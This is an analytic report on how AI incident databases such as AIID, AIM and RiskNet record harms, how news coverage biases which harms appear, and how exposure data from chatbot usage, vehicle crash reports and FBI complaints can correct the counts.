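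In early December 2026, the 20 newest entries in the OECD's AIM, dated 4 to 6 December, consisted of nine incidents and 11 hazards. All nine incidents appear to be misuse. Five involved generated or altered images or video, including sexual images of schoolgirls in Italy, an extortion scheme in India and political videos during Taiwan's elections. The other four involved phishing emails, cheating in an exam, copied dress designs, and criminals' use of automated accounts to recruit children.

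None of the nine was an error, a biased decision or a hallucination. Three days of news is too little to estimate a percentage, but the list is consistent with AIID's recent entries, in which misuse accounts for more than half of the incidents dated 2025.

The 11 hazards are very different. Five concern fears that AI could break encryption, and two of those describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Three are warnings from public figures. Two of these warnings come from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, probably from a single speech, although the machine-written summaries spell her name in two ways. The remaining three cover an Indian drone test, new humanoid robots from Samsung and a Chinese arms company, and Tesla's plans for autonomous driving. AIID's editors would probably reject nearly all of them.

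Both entries about new military hardware in this list are hazards, so the inclusion of hazards explains much of AIM's warfare coverage, at least here. It explains less of the election coverage, because AIM counts the Taiwanese videos as an incident and they would probably qualify for AIID too. AIID also has a large group of election deepfakes from Kosovo.

Even with hazards left out, AIM's entries do not all match AIID's definition, or even the OECD's own. In one of the nine incidents, a scammer used generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man in Taiwan for funeral expenses, but bank staff and the police stopped him from paying. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, so this should have been a hazard at most. AIM's software classified the case as an incident even though it described the harm as "narrowly averted".

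AIM and AIID agree most clearly on the rise of deepfakes, though some of AIM's entries are stories about the rise itself. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), for example, is an AIM entry for an article reporting that the volume of deepfakes had grown by nearly 900%, or almost tenfold. That reported growth adds only one entry to AIM's total, and AIM then counts an outside estimate of the trend as a data point in its own.

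### Harms to workers

The OECD had job losses in mind from the start, and its article about AIM's purpose listed unemployment in skilled occupations among the negative outcomes of AI. AIID has no direct way to filter for workers, so labour is a good test of how much a database's labels affect what people can find in it.

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both databases on 1 August 2024. AIM could be searched using only filters. Setting the affected stakeholder to "workers", the country to the United States and the start date to January 2023 returned 600 incidents based on 6,744 news reports.

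Ledford searched the reports for all 721 incidents in AIID for seven terms, which matched about 127 incidents. Ledford then read the matching reports and kept the 57 incidents in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace.

| Search term | Incidents found | Labour-related | Precision | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 100% | 11% |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 59% | 39% |
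| Firing | 19 | 11 | 58% | 19% |
| Unemployment | 8 | 4 | 50% | 7% |
| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 48% | 37% |
| Worker death | 17 | 8 | 47% | 14% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 33% | 19% |

Each search term returned less than two fifths of the labour-related incidents. "Scheduling" returned only labour-related incidents, but all of them were disputes over software that sets workers' shifts. "Compensation" also returned incidents about payments to consumers. Even the full set of 57 may be incomplete, because the search would miss any incident whose reports used none of the seven terms.

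The figures of 600 and 57 do not fairly measure how much labour harm each database holds. The AIM search covered one country over 19 months, while the AIID search covered the whole world and every year on record. Ledford also excluded speculation, whereas AIM had marked 35% of its worker incidents, and 25% of all its incidents, as "future threat", its closest label at the time to today's hazards. Removing the future threats would still leave about 390 worker incidents, so speculation accounts for only part of the gap.

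Much of the rest probably comes from how broadly AIM applies the label. Ledford found that the label covered people who build AI systems as well as people whose work the systems change. In the December 2026 list, AIM tags workers as affected in two of the 20 entries, one about the Vietnamese designer whose dresses were copied and one about Nigerian army officers who appeared in fake images and biographies. The designer might count under Ledford's rules, since an artist's style counts as part of the artist's labour. The officers would not, because deepfakes are excluded unless an employer required them.

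News coverage also shapes the AIM results. Ledford found that the worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where disputes over copyright and performers' likenesses were common. Ledford also found that the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage regardless of how exposed the industry was to harm from AI, so an actor's fear of replacement can be much more visible in AIM than a warehouse worker's injury.

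In AIID, most known labour harms are labelled outside domain 6 of the MIT taxonomy, which includes inequality and poorer jobs, so counting that domain alone understates harm to workers. Domain 6 had only 24 of the 1,498 incidents labelled in June 2026, whereas Ledford had found 57 labour-related incidents in a database half that size. The model assigns one domain per incident, so a robot that injures a worker will usually count as a system failure, and incidents like Amazon's recruiting tool, which ranked women lower, will usually count as discrimination.

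Failures of AI agents are similarly hard to count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which introduces a separate collection for them, finds that AIM, AIAAIC and the MIT Tracker have no explicit field for how an agent failed. AIID covers this only partly, through optional labels. Anyone who wanted to count such failures would have to search by keyword and read the reports, as Ledford did.

### RiskNet and the Chinese press

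Much of the news behind AIID and AIM is in English. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws most of its event reports from a licensed commercial collection of 2.98 million negative news articles about AI from China, dated October 2023 to December 2025. It also uses 674 million English articles from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, along with smaller Chinese sources and the reports in AIID and AIAAIC.

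Software first searches the general news archives for AI-related keywords. A language model then reads the candidates from every source and separates reports of specific events from general discussion of risk. To count as a report of an event, an article must name a main actor, a type of incident, a related AI system, and a time or place. RiskNet builds incidents only from these reports, so a speech about human extinction, which AIM counts as a hazard, should not become an incident.

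That rule excludes many articles. When people labelled a random sample of 2,000 articles about AI, they found 193 that described a specific harmful or risky event and 407 that discussed risk in general. The other 1,400 did not concern risk. Because general discussion was about twice as common as reports of events, a collection that includes it can have a very different mix of topics from one that doesn't.

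The remaining step is to group reports of the same event. Zhang and colleagues first grouped two reports together if both matched a third, but this merged more than 260,000 reports into one incident. They then required every report in a group to match every other. This produced 54,386 incidents from 264,776 reports, an average of about five per incident, though 30% of the incidents have only one report.

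The strict rule splits some incidents into several groups. On a test set of 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups, 36% too many. If it overcounted by the same proportion across all of RiskNet, RiskNet would contain about 40,000 distinct incidents, still more than 20 times as many as AIID.

RiskNet uses the MIT subdomains, so its results can be set beside the older labels on AIID's site.

| MIT subdomain | AIID (988 incidents) | RiskNet (54,386 incidents) |
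|---|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 25.6% | 19.8% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.5% | 11.8% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks, with 2.1 Leaking or inferring sensitive information | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 11.6% | below 6% |
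| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 8.5% | below 6% |

Errors are the largest category in both columns, and false information has almost the same share in each. Security differs most, with cyberattacks and weapons accounting for six incidents in the AIID data but nearly a fifth of RiskNet.

Some of that difference comes from the rules. An incident in RiskNet can have several domain labels, while the model gives each AIID incident only one. An incident in RiskNet must also involve a related AI system, but Zhang and colleagues describe no equivalent of AIID's "but-for" test, so an attack in which AI played a small part could qualify. The sources also matter, because a commercial supplier had already selected the Chinese articles as negative news, and that selection may include many security stories that nobody would submit to AIID.

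The labels are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that their model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, was 0.58 over all subdomain labels. It was only 0.37 when every subdomain counted equally, so the model does poorly on the rarer ones. Its 93% accuracy means little, because for an incident with one label, a model that assigned none would still get 24 of the 25 possible labels right.

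Labelling mistakes alone probably can't explain the gap in cyberattacks and weapons. Even if half of RiskNet's labels for that subdomain were wrong, about 9% of its incidents would still belong there, roughly 15 times AIID's share. The lower share for discrimination is less certain, since the model may have missed many cases.

### What agreement between the collections is worth

The collections overlap too much for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. For example, one widely reported deepfake of a famous politician can produce three entries, because a contributor can submit it to AIID, the OECD's software can pick it up for AIM, and RiskNet can find it in Common Crawl.

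Suppose 100 deepfake scams and 1,000 biased rejections of job applicants occur in a month, and the press reports half of the scams but only one in 100 of the rejections. The news will contain 50 scams and 10 rejections. Every collection carefully compiled from this news will contain five times as many scams as rejections, although rejections were ten times as common.

Pooling the collections doesn't help much either. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from AIM, AIAAIC and AIID to study responses to incidents, but 7,027 (72%) came from AIM. They describe the result as a taxonomy of "media-visible" responses.

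RiskNet's sources are more independent of AIID and AIAAIC than its methods are. The two databases supply only about 2% of its event reports, so they barely affect its totals. But Zhang and colleagues used them to train the software that groups reports and to test the keyword filter, which recognised 9,138 of the databases' 9,561 articles (96%). This test shows that the filter can find the kind of story that earlier collections had already found, but not how many harms are missing from every collection.

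Agreement between collections helps rule out some explanations. If AIM's software and AIID's editors both find many deepfakes, the result is unlikely to come from one editor's interests or one model's mistakes. The similar shares of false information in AIID and RiskNet are somewhat stronger evidence, because two thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from the commercial Chinese collection. However, Chinese outlets also cover well-known foreign cases. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who compare countries or languages to publish the mix of sources alongside the counts.

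## How does reliance on news decide which harms appear?

A harm can be common and serious without ever becoming a database record, because somebody first has to notice it, connect it with AI and make it public. Mengesha and colleagues divide this path into six filters, which a case must pass in order:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and somebody could notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises that an AI system was involved.
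3. Recording: evidence of the harm exists and survives.
4. Disclosure: the evidence reaches someone who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The press matters most at the fourth filter, but it affects the others too. Journalists discover some harms themselves, and their wording often determines whether readers connect a harm with AI.

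### How each filter loses cases

Many harms are invisible to the people they affect. A woman who is refused a loan can't see that the lender's software also refuses most of her neighbours. Automated monitoring misses problems too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though the operators had good reason to look for failures. When a harm is spread thinly over many people, the provider may have no sign of it, and detection then depends on someone affected complaining.

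Harm is easy to attribute to AI when the output itself is harmful, as with a fake video, but much harder when software contributes to a decision. Paeth and colleagues point out that sometimes nobody can find out whether the harm would have happened without the AI. In addition, AIM's software considers only news clusters with AI-related tags. A story about wrongly stopped welfare payments would probably not get such a tag if it never mentioned an algorithm.

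Wrongly attributing content to AI can also add cases. Many recent AIID titles describe a video or image as "purportedly" AI-generated, and some of these videos and images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

Evidence of an incident may be lost or never recorded. A phone call in a cloned voice leaves no audio unless someone records it. Paeth and colleagues note that a company's logs may omit relevant details, and that someone may destroy or corrupt them. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems of AI agents may not keep enough information to reconstruct what an agent did.

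Testimony can take the place of physical evidence. In Incident 597, students at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated fake nude images of their classmates. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the police recovered no images, but that students and staff said they had seen them in private chats. Parents organised, one of the girls and her mother met lawmakers, and the case became one of the best documented in AIID. A similar case might go unrecorded if the family had less time or confidence to pursue it.

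Harms inside organisations probably stay out of the databases mainly because nobody discloses them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM with the securities filings of the American-listed companies involved. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Since all 1,901 were already in a database, nearly all must have come to light in some other way. Companies probably report an even smaller share of the harms that no database contains, because a filing that admitted one would be likely to attract a news story.

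AIID has tried asking companies directly, and since 2023 its editors have marked reports that contain an official response from a system's developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 marked reports and found that only five were direct, proactive statements from a responsible company. None of the five explained the failure in enough technical detail for others to learn much from it. Employees may know more, but *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that confidentiality can stop developers inside companies from sharing records of unexpected AI behaviour. Popchanovska and colleagues describe news-based records as showing what organisations choose to publicise, plus what courts, regulators and journalists make public.

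Public records are incomplete even in aviation, which has legal duties to investigate accidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

A harm reported in the news may still be missing from a database. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three databases as they stood in early September 2026, removed duplicates and dropped AIM entries without actual harm. Of the 9,001 remaining incidents, 6,129 (68%) were in AIM but not in AIID or AIAAIC, the two databases that people compile by hand. Some of these may be duplicates that the merging missed, or cases that AIID's editors would reject. Still, the press had covered all of them, so AIID and AIAAIC probably miss a large share of the AI harms that reach the news.

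The last filter is each collection's rules for what to include. AIID requires a specific event, so it might exclude a well-researched article about translators losing their work to AI because the article describes a trend, even if the harm is real. AIAAIC also accepts "issues", so it could include the same article. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) describes AIAAIC as emphasising broader effects such as job displacement, environmental damage and misleading marketing.

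### The arithmetic

The inclusion probability of a harm is the chance that one occurrence of it ends up as a record. If N is the true number of events and R the expected number of records, then:

R = N × p, with p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each pᵢ is the chance that a case passes filter i after passing all the earlier ones. This condition matters because the filters are linked. A lawsuit names the AI system and produces documents that become public, so a case that reaches court is much more likely than an average case to pass the later filters.

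The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works:

| | Biased credit refusals | Celebrity deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.05 | 1 |
| Attribution | 0.2 | 1 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 1 |
| Disclosure | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Capture | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Scope | 0.8 | 1 |
| Inclusion probability (p) | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| True events (N) | 100,000 | 100 |
| Expected records (R) | 10 | 50 |

In this example, the refusals are a thousand times as common as the deepfakes, but the database contains five times as many deepfakes as refusals. Anyone who worked only from the records would wrongly conclude that the deepfakes are more common, and could not detect the error.

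A more moderate difference in the chances at each filter still produces a large gap in the number of records. Suppose two harms each occur 1,000 times. Cases of the first have an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters, and cases of the second have a 50% chance. About 262 cases of the first harm become records (0.8⁶ = 0.262), compared with about 16 of the second (0.5⁶ = 0.016), a 17-fold difference.

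A change at one filter can also look like a change in the harm. Suppose a new law made lenders publish their refusal rates by district, and the share of biased refusals detected rose from 0.05 to 0.5. The expected number of records would rise from 10 to 100, and a chart of them would suggest a tenfold increase in bias even though lenders' behavior had not changed.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If the chance that an event gets recorded stays the same, a doubling of records means a doubling of events. But that chance probably does change. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* found that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even though such accidents became rarer. If the chance that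 AI misuse gets recorded has doubled since 2022, the eightfold rise in misuse reports would correspond to a fourfold rise in misuse.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that public interest in AI inflates AIID's counts, but that routine incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes ordinary. It says under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect. That is plausible for familiar harms such as lawyers citing invented cases. The first such incident made news around the world, but later ones may get only a paragraph in a legal newsletter.

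Mengesha and colleagues rate each harm's probability of inclusion as high, moderate or low, but don't give numerical values. Without them, nobody can calculate the true count by dividing the number of records by the probability of inclusion.

### Why some harms get through

Each of the four common types of harm includes some cases that nearly always become public and others that almost never do.

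| Type | Likely to become a record | Likely to be lost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A deepfake of a celebrity promoting an investment | A voice-clone scam whose victim tells nobody | Disclosure |
| Error | A fatal crash of a self-driving car | A faulty forecast that staff correct inside a company | Disclosure |
| Bias | A wrongful arrest after a false face match | A credit model that marks down certain postcodes | Detection |
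| Hallucination | An invented case in a court filing | False advice that a chatbot user believes | Detection |

A deepfake of a celebrity endorsement easily meets almost every condition for news coverage. The celebrity knows the endorsement is false, has a motive to say so, and usually has a publicist to help. The video remains as evidence, and the celebrity's fame makes the story worth printing in other countries. Richards and colleagues found 44 incidents of attempted or successful scams in which neither the maker nor the user of the AI system was known. Nearly all involved deepfakes, many of them of prominent people.

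Harm to ordinary people is less likely to reach the news. Someone who sends money after a call in a relative's cloned voice may be too embarrassed to tell anyone, or may think the caller was a good mimic. Some cases do reach the databases, such as Incident 1482, in which a man in Washington reportedly faced a $13,000 extortion demand in his daughter's voice. Failed attempts are even less visible, since neither the attacker nor the intended victim has much reason to report them.

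A fatal crash brings police, and often a regulator with the power to demand the vehicle's data. Mengesha and colleagues use such crashes as an example of high inclusion probability. The investigation also improves the quality of the record. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle. The study could do this because transport authorities had published detailed reports, which most AI incidents lack. When a car brakes for no reason and nobody is hurt, the driver will probably drive on without reporting it.

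A chatbot's false citations in a court filing come to light because lawyers check the other side's references. The filing is usually public, and a judge who imposes a penalty explains in writing what went wrong, so a reporter needs little more than the judge's order to write the story. If the same chatbot gives someone at home a false answer about a drug interaction, that person may never discover the mistake, and if they fall ill, they may not connect the illness with the answer.

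Mengesha and colleagues imagine the opposite case, a biased credit model in a country where English is not the main language. The model penalises residents of certain postcodes, but no applicant can afford to sue and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Usually only the lender has the applications that would reveal the bias.

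Some cases of bias reach the databases through lawsuits, studies or a single obvious victim. AIID lists a claim that Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers (Incident 1575) and the case of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police reportedly arrested after a false face match (Incident 1545). The recorded bias cases therefore probably lean towards policing and people with lawyers. Face recognition may look like the main source of AI bias only because it most often produces a named victim.

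Companies usually fix internal errors without making them public, and customers may never know. Incident 1471 is one exception, in which an AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it. But Meta is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, and a similar mistake at a regional insurer would be much less likely to become news.

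The chance that an incident is recorded varies widely within each type, so a single inclusion probability for "errors" or "misuse" averages over very different events and will change if the mix of events changes. If AI errors move from roads into offices, for example, the number of recorded errors could fall while the true number rises.

### Who submits the cases, and about whom

Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%) of the 5,866 submissions AIID had received by mid-2026. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named contributors in 2024, so the named group has grown slowly.

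The named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but the distribution was very uneven. In data from March 2025, Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most prolific were current or former AIID editors. Most contributors send in incidents they come across in their reading rather than searching for them, although some use keyword alerts or translation software. Whether AIID records a story therefore depends heavily on what a few dozen people happen to read.

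The interests of the people who submit reports can affect which harms appear in the data. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and warned that this focus might reflect the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. The number of reports under an incident is also a poor measure of public attention. In the same study, one prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

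Country and language matter at least as much. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries accounted for 60% of AIAAIC's incidents. In AIID, most incidents involved systems from American companies, and the most common sources were American and European newspapers. Richards and colleagues describe AIID's reports as almost all in English. Large technology companies developed or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents they studied. This reflects these companies' wide reach, but also that a story about Google is easier to sell than one about an unknown supplier.

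Atherton's search of the Kosovo press shows how much of this gap comes from databases missing cases that were already reported. Local journalists had covered the cases, but contributors elsewhere had not seen them. The local press in many other countries may also have reported similar cases that the databases lack.

Databases that collect news automatically don't depend on contributors, but they still depend on what editors choose to print. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which sorted articles by MIT domain, found that coverage of AI risks varied between countries and with the political leaning of American outlets. Three domains received little coverage: system failures, privacy and security, and human-computer interaction. The study included coverage of risks that had not yet caused harm, so its results can't be converted into rates for incidents. They do suggest that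 counts from different countries' press would show different mixes of harms, even if the actual harms were the same.

AIID includes incidents even when the developer is unknown. Booth reported that these make up more than a third of its incidents since 2023. In the older, smaller dataset that Richards and colleagues used, both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of incidents, and 80% of those involved deepfakes.

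AIID requires an identifiable AI system, but not a known model or maker. Viewers can suspect AI from watching a fake video, but someone whose insurance claim is refused may learn that AI was involved only if the insurer admits it. Anonymous misuse can therefore enter the database fairly easily, whereas when the developer behind an error or biased decision is unknown, it is often because nobody knew AI was involved.

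### Harms without an event

News articles usually report recent events, so harms that develop without a distinct event are less likely to appear. A child who has slowly stopped seeing friends, for example, is unlikely to be the subject of an article unless something worse follows. Jiao and colleagues, who studied incidents involving children, expect their data to undercount growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term trouble with regulating emotions. All 1,331 of their cases came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contains a child's own account.

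Richards and colleagues argue that news-based data are also likely to exclude harms that nobody has clearly described or investigated. Before people had a word for deepfakes, for instance, a victim would have found it harder to explain what had happened, and a contributor would not have known what to search for.

Socioeconomic and environmental harms are the clearest gap in the figures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier analysis of AIID shows no more than three such incidents in any year. Labelling explains part of the gap. Another reason is that lost work, lower wages and higher electricity demand build up gradually, and AI is rarely their only cause. They are therefore unlikely to be attributed to AI or to meet AIID's requirement for a specific event.

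When such harms do appear, it is often because someone has turned them into an event. Five of the 148 incidents in Atherton's list for May to July 2026 are under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. One of them, Incident 1559, is an allegation that pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. It has a date in June 2022, although any overcharging would have been a few cents at a time over a long period.

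AIID does include some harms to society as a whole. Paeth and colleagues cite Incident 348, in which YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any individual viewer was harmed, and they call incidents like this perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Mylius told Booth that single incidents involving privacy, rights and misinformation look minor but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

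Company filings don't fill this gap. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk behind each incident, either before it happened or in the next filing. The warning was missing in 33% of cases of system failure and in 98% of cases of disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that investors have little reason to worry about these harms because they fall on the public at large, so no particular person can claim against the company.

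In November 2024, for example, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had no matching warning in its filings. The incident still entered a database, perhaps because the people harmed were journalists.

### What a minimum count can support

AIID's editors know about these gaps. Atherton told Booth that all the news reporting in the world captures only "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms", but said news is still one of the best public sources. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns users of the Tracker that voluntary reporting inevitably introduces some sampling bias. Mengesha and colleagues add that the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record.

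The case for using news as a source is convincing, at least for now. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring AI-specific incident reports, with New York's requirement starting in 2027. Those laws cover a narrow range of harms and don't require authorities to publish the reports. Without news, researchers would have almost no source that covers all types of AI harm.

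Incident records can show that a harm exists, or that it has happened at least a certain number of times. One documented wrongful arrest is enough to disprove a police department's claim that its system has never caused one. But the records must describe separate, real events and label them correctly. If they include duplicates, trend stories or unproven allegations, the minimum may be too high.

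As Mengesha and colleagues argue, under-reporting outweighs double counting when an incident is unlikely to be included, but not for harms that nearly always make the news. Suppose ten fatal robotaxi crashes happen in a year, nine reach AIM, and each of those nine produces two entries. AIM would then show 18 crashes instead of ten. The count is therefore least reliable as a lower bound for the most visible harms. For the least visible harms, it is almost certainly a valid lower bound, but far too low to be of much use.

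Minimum counts can't be used to rank the categories by frequency, even when every count is correct. If there were at least 50 deepfakes and at least 10 biased refusals, there could still have been 100 refusals or 100,000. Showing that deepfakes were more common would also require a maximum for refusals, and the databases don't provide maximums for any category.

The formula gives the exact condition. Harm A is truly more common than harm B only if:

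R_A / R_B > p_A / p_B

A type of harm that leads in the records is actually more common only if its lead is larger than its advantage in getting recorded. The Tracker's June 2026 data contain 567 incidents of misuse and 243 of discrimination and toxicity, a ratio of 2.3. If misuse is more than 2.3 times as likely to be recorded, discrimination and toxicity are actually more common. Across six filters, that takes an advantage of only about 15% at each, because 1.15⁶ is roughly 2.3. An advantage of that size seems quite likely, given how much easier it is to recognise a fake video than a biased credit model.

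The gap is much wider between misuse, with 567 incidents, and socioeconomic and environmental harms, with 24. For the true order to be the reverse, a misuse incident would have to be about 24 times as likely to be included, which would take an advantage of about 70% at each filter. A celebrity scam could plausibly have that advantage over a gradual loss of freelance work.

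## What changes when harms are counted from other records?

The number of database records of a harm depends on how often people use the AI systems involved, how often each use does harm, and how likely each case is to become a record:

R = E × h × p

R and p are again the expected number of records and the inclusion probability. The true number of events is now split into E, the number of uses in which the harm could have occurred (the exposure), and h, the harm per use. If R rises sixfold, the cause could be a rise in p, E or h. News-based databases measure only R, but crash reports, court decisions, complaints to the police and companies' own data sometimes help estimate the other three.

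### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues examined one harm in detail. They looked at conversations from 2024 and 2025 in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many each year the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

The database counts were confusing. AIID's matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while AIM's counts for those years fell from eight and 77 to one and three individual cases after cleaning. A language model's estimates of the separate harms described in each AIID entry totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, at least a 5,000-fold increase. Nearly all of that increase came from two composite narratives, one about OpenAI's figures on suicidal users and one about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

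No public source counts these conversations directly, so the researchers built an estimate in three steps:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States. Allowing for ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%, weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million to 243 million.
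2. **Conversations.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every week and every chatbot, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Responses.** OpenAI also published how often its models gave undesired responses in tests. From these the researchers assumed a rate of 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

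| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | about 4 million | about 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.7/3, or about 0.57 times |

The total harm therefore rose by about two thirds, while the harm per conversation fell by almost half. (The paper prints the last division inverted, as 3/1.7.) Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but each use is becoming safer. They call a pattern "escalating" if harm per use rises and exposure does not fall.

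AIID's entries grew sixfold over the same period, much faster than the estimated harm. If the estimate is right, such a conversation became about 3.5 times as likely to lead to an entry. Entries about individual people rose from two to six, so the likelihood still nearly doubled if only those are counted. The comparison is rough because those entries mostly concern suicides and suicidal crises, which may not have grown at the same rate as bad responses. But it is some evidence that the inclusion probability changed.

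### How good is the estimate?

The researchers give their estimate medium confidence because it combines indirect sources. The 0.15% comes from one company at one time, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in chatbot use. The 0.60 rate for 2024 is an assumption based on tests of GPT-4o, and OpenAI published no figures for earlier models. The tests used conversations that OpenAI called "challenging". Ordinary ones probably went wrong less often, which would make both totals too high.

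Applying ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot is also risky. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, and many teenagers use services that let them talk to artificial characters. The largest of these, Character.AI, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. Its characters tend to agree with users, so their responses to a suicidal teenager could be worse than ChatGPT's. As of May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

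To express the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues let each harm figure vary by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random combinations. This gave weights of 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". These weights aren't quite right, because the simulation treats the four figures as independent, when the harm figures are the exposure figures multiplied by a rate of undesired responses. An error in the number of users changes both by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the harm per conversation. The harm per conversation still depends on whether OpenAI's rates of undesired responses are right and whether they hold for other chatbots.

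Yearly totals also hide a reversal. Under the paper's assumptions, undesired responses rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to roughly 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 by December 2025. That was slightly below the January 2024 level, despite seven times as many users, because newer models had a lower rate of undesired responses. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period. These figures are not estimates of how many suicides chatbots contributed to, which remains unknown.

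### Errors: crash reports on automated vehicles

Errors by self-driving cars are better documented in independent records than any other AI error. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required specified manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. A crash must be reported if the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of it and, for example, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing or someone went to hospital. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them about property damage.

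The databases contain far fewer cases. As of June 2026, AIID had 314 incidents in the domain of system failures, covering every kind of AI and every year on record. AIM probably added about 300 vehicle incidents worldwide in 2025, including stories that didn't involve a crash.

Crash reports nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the distance driven more than tripled, from about 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. The researchers assign a 91% probability to "mitigating" here, a much firmer result than for chatbots.

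The mileage estimates are the weak part of this calculation. The 2024 figure is interpolated linearly between an industry association's estimates. For 2025, the researchers took milestones that Waymo had announced and scaled them up using Waymo's share of the industry. They averaged two figures for that share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The share of crash reports is a poor guide to mileage because it matches the share of miles only if Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles using 49% alone and about 7.5 using 68% alone. Both are below 9.4, so the rate falls whichever share is used.

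The crash reports also have selection effects. Two companies may report the same crash, and first reports are often incomplete. The reporting criteria apply regardless of who was at fault, so a report may describe a human driver hitting a stationary robotaxi. That crash would probably not meet AIID's requirement that the AI helped to cause the harm. Companies file no crash report when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything. The rate also can't show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers without the same figures for ordinary cars on similar roads.

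### Misuse: complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of about 1,009,000 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2%) referred to AI, with losses of $893 million (4% of all losses). Investment fraud was the largest type, with 4,356 complaints and $632 million in losses, followed by extortion with 1,764 complaints. The types listed for AI complaints add up to about 13,500, so around 40% of these complaints have no type in the published table.

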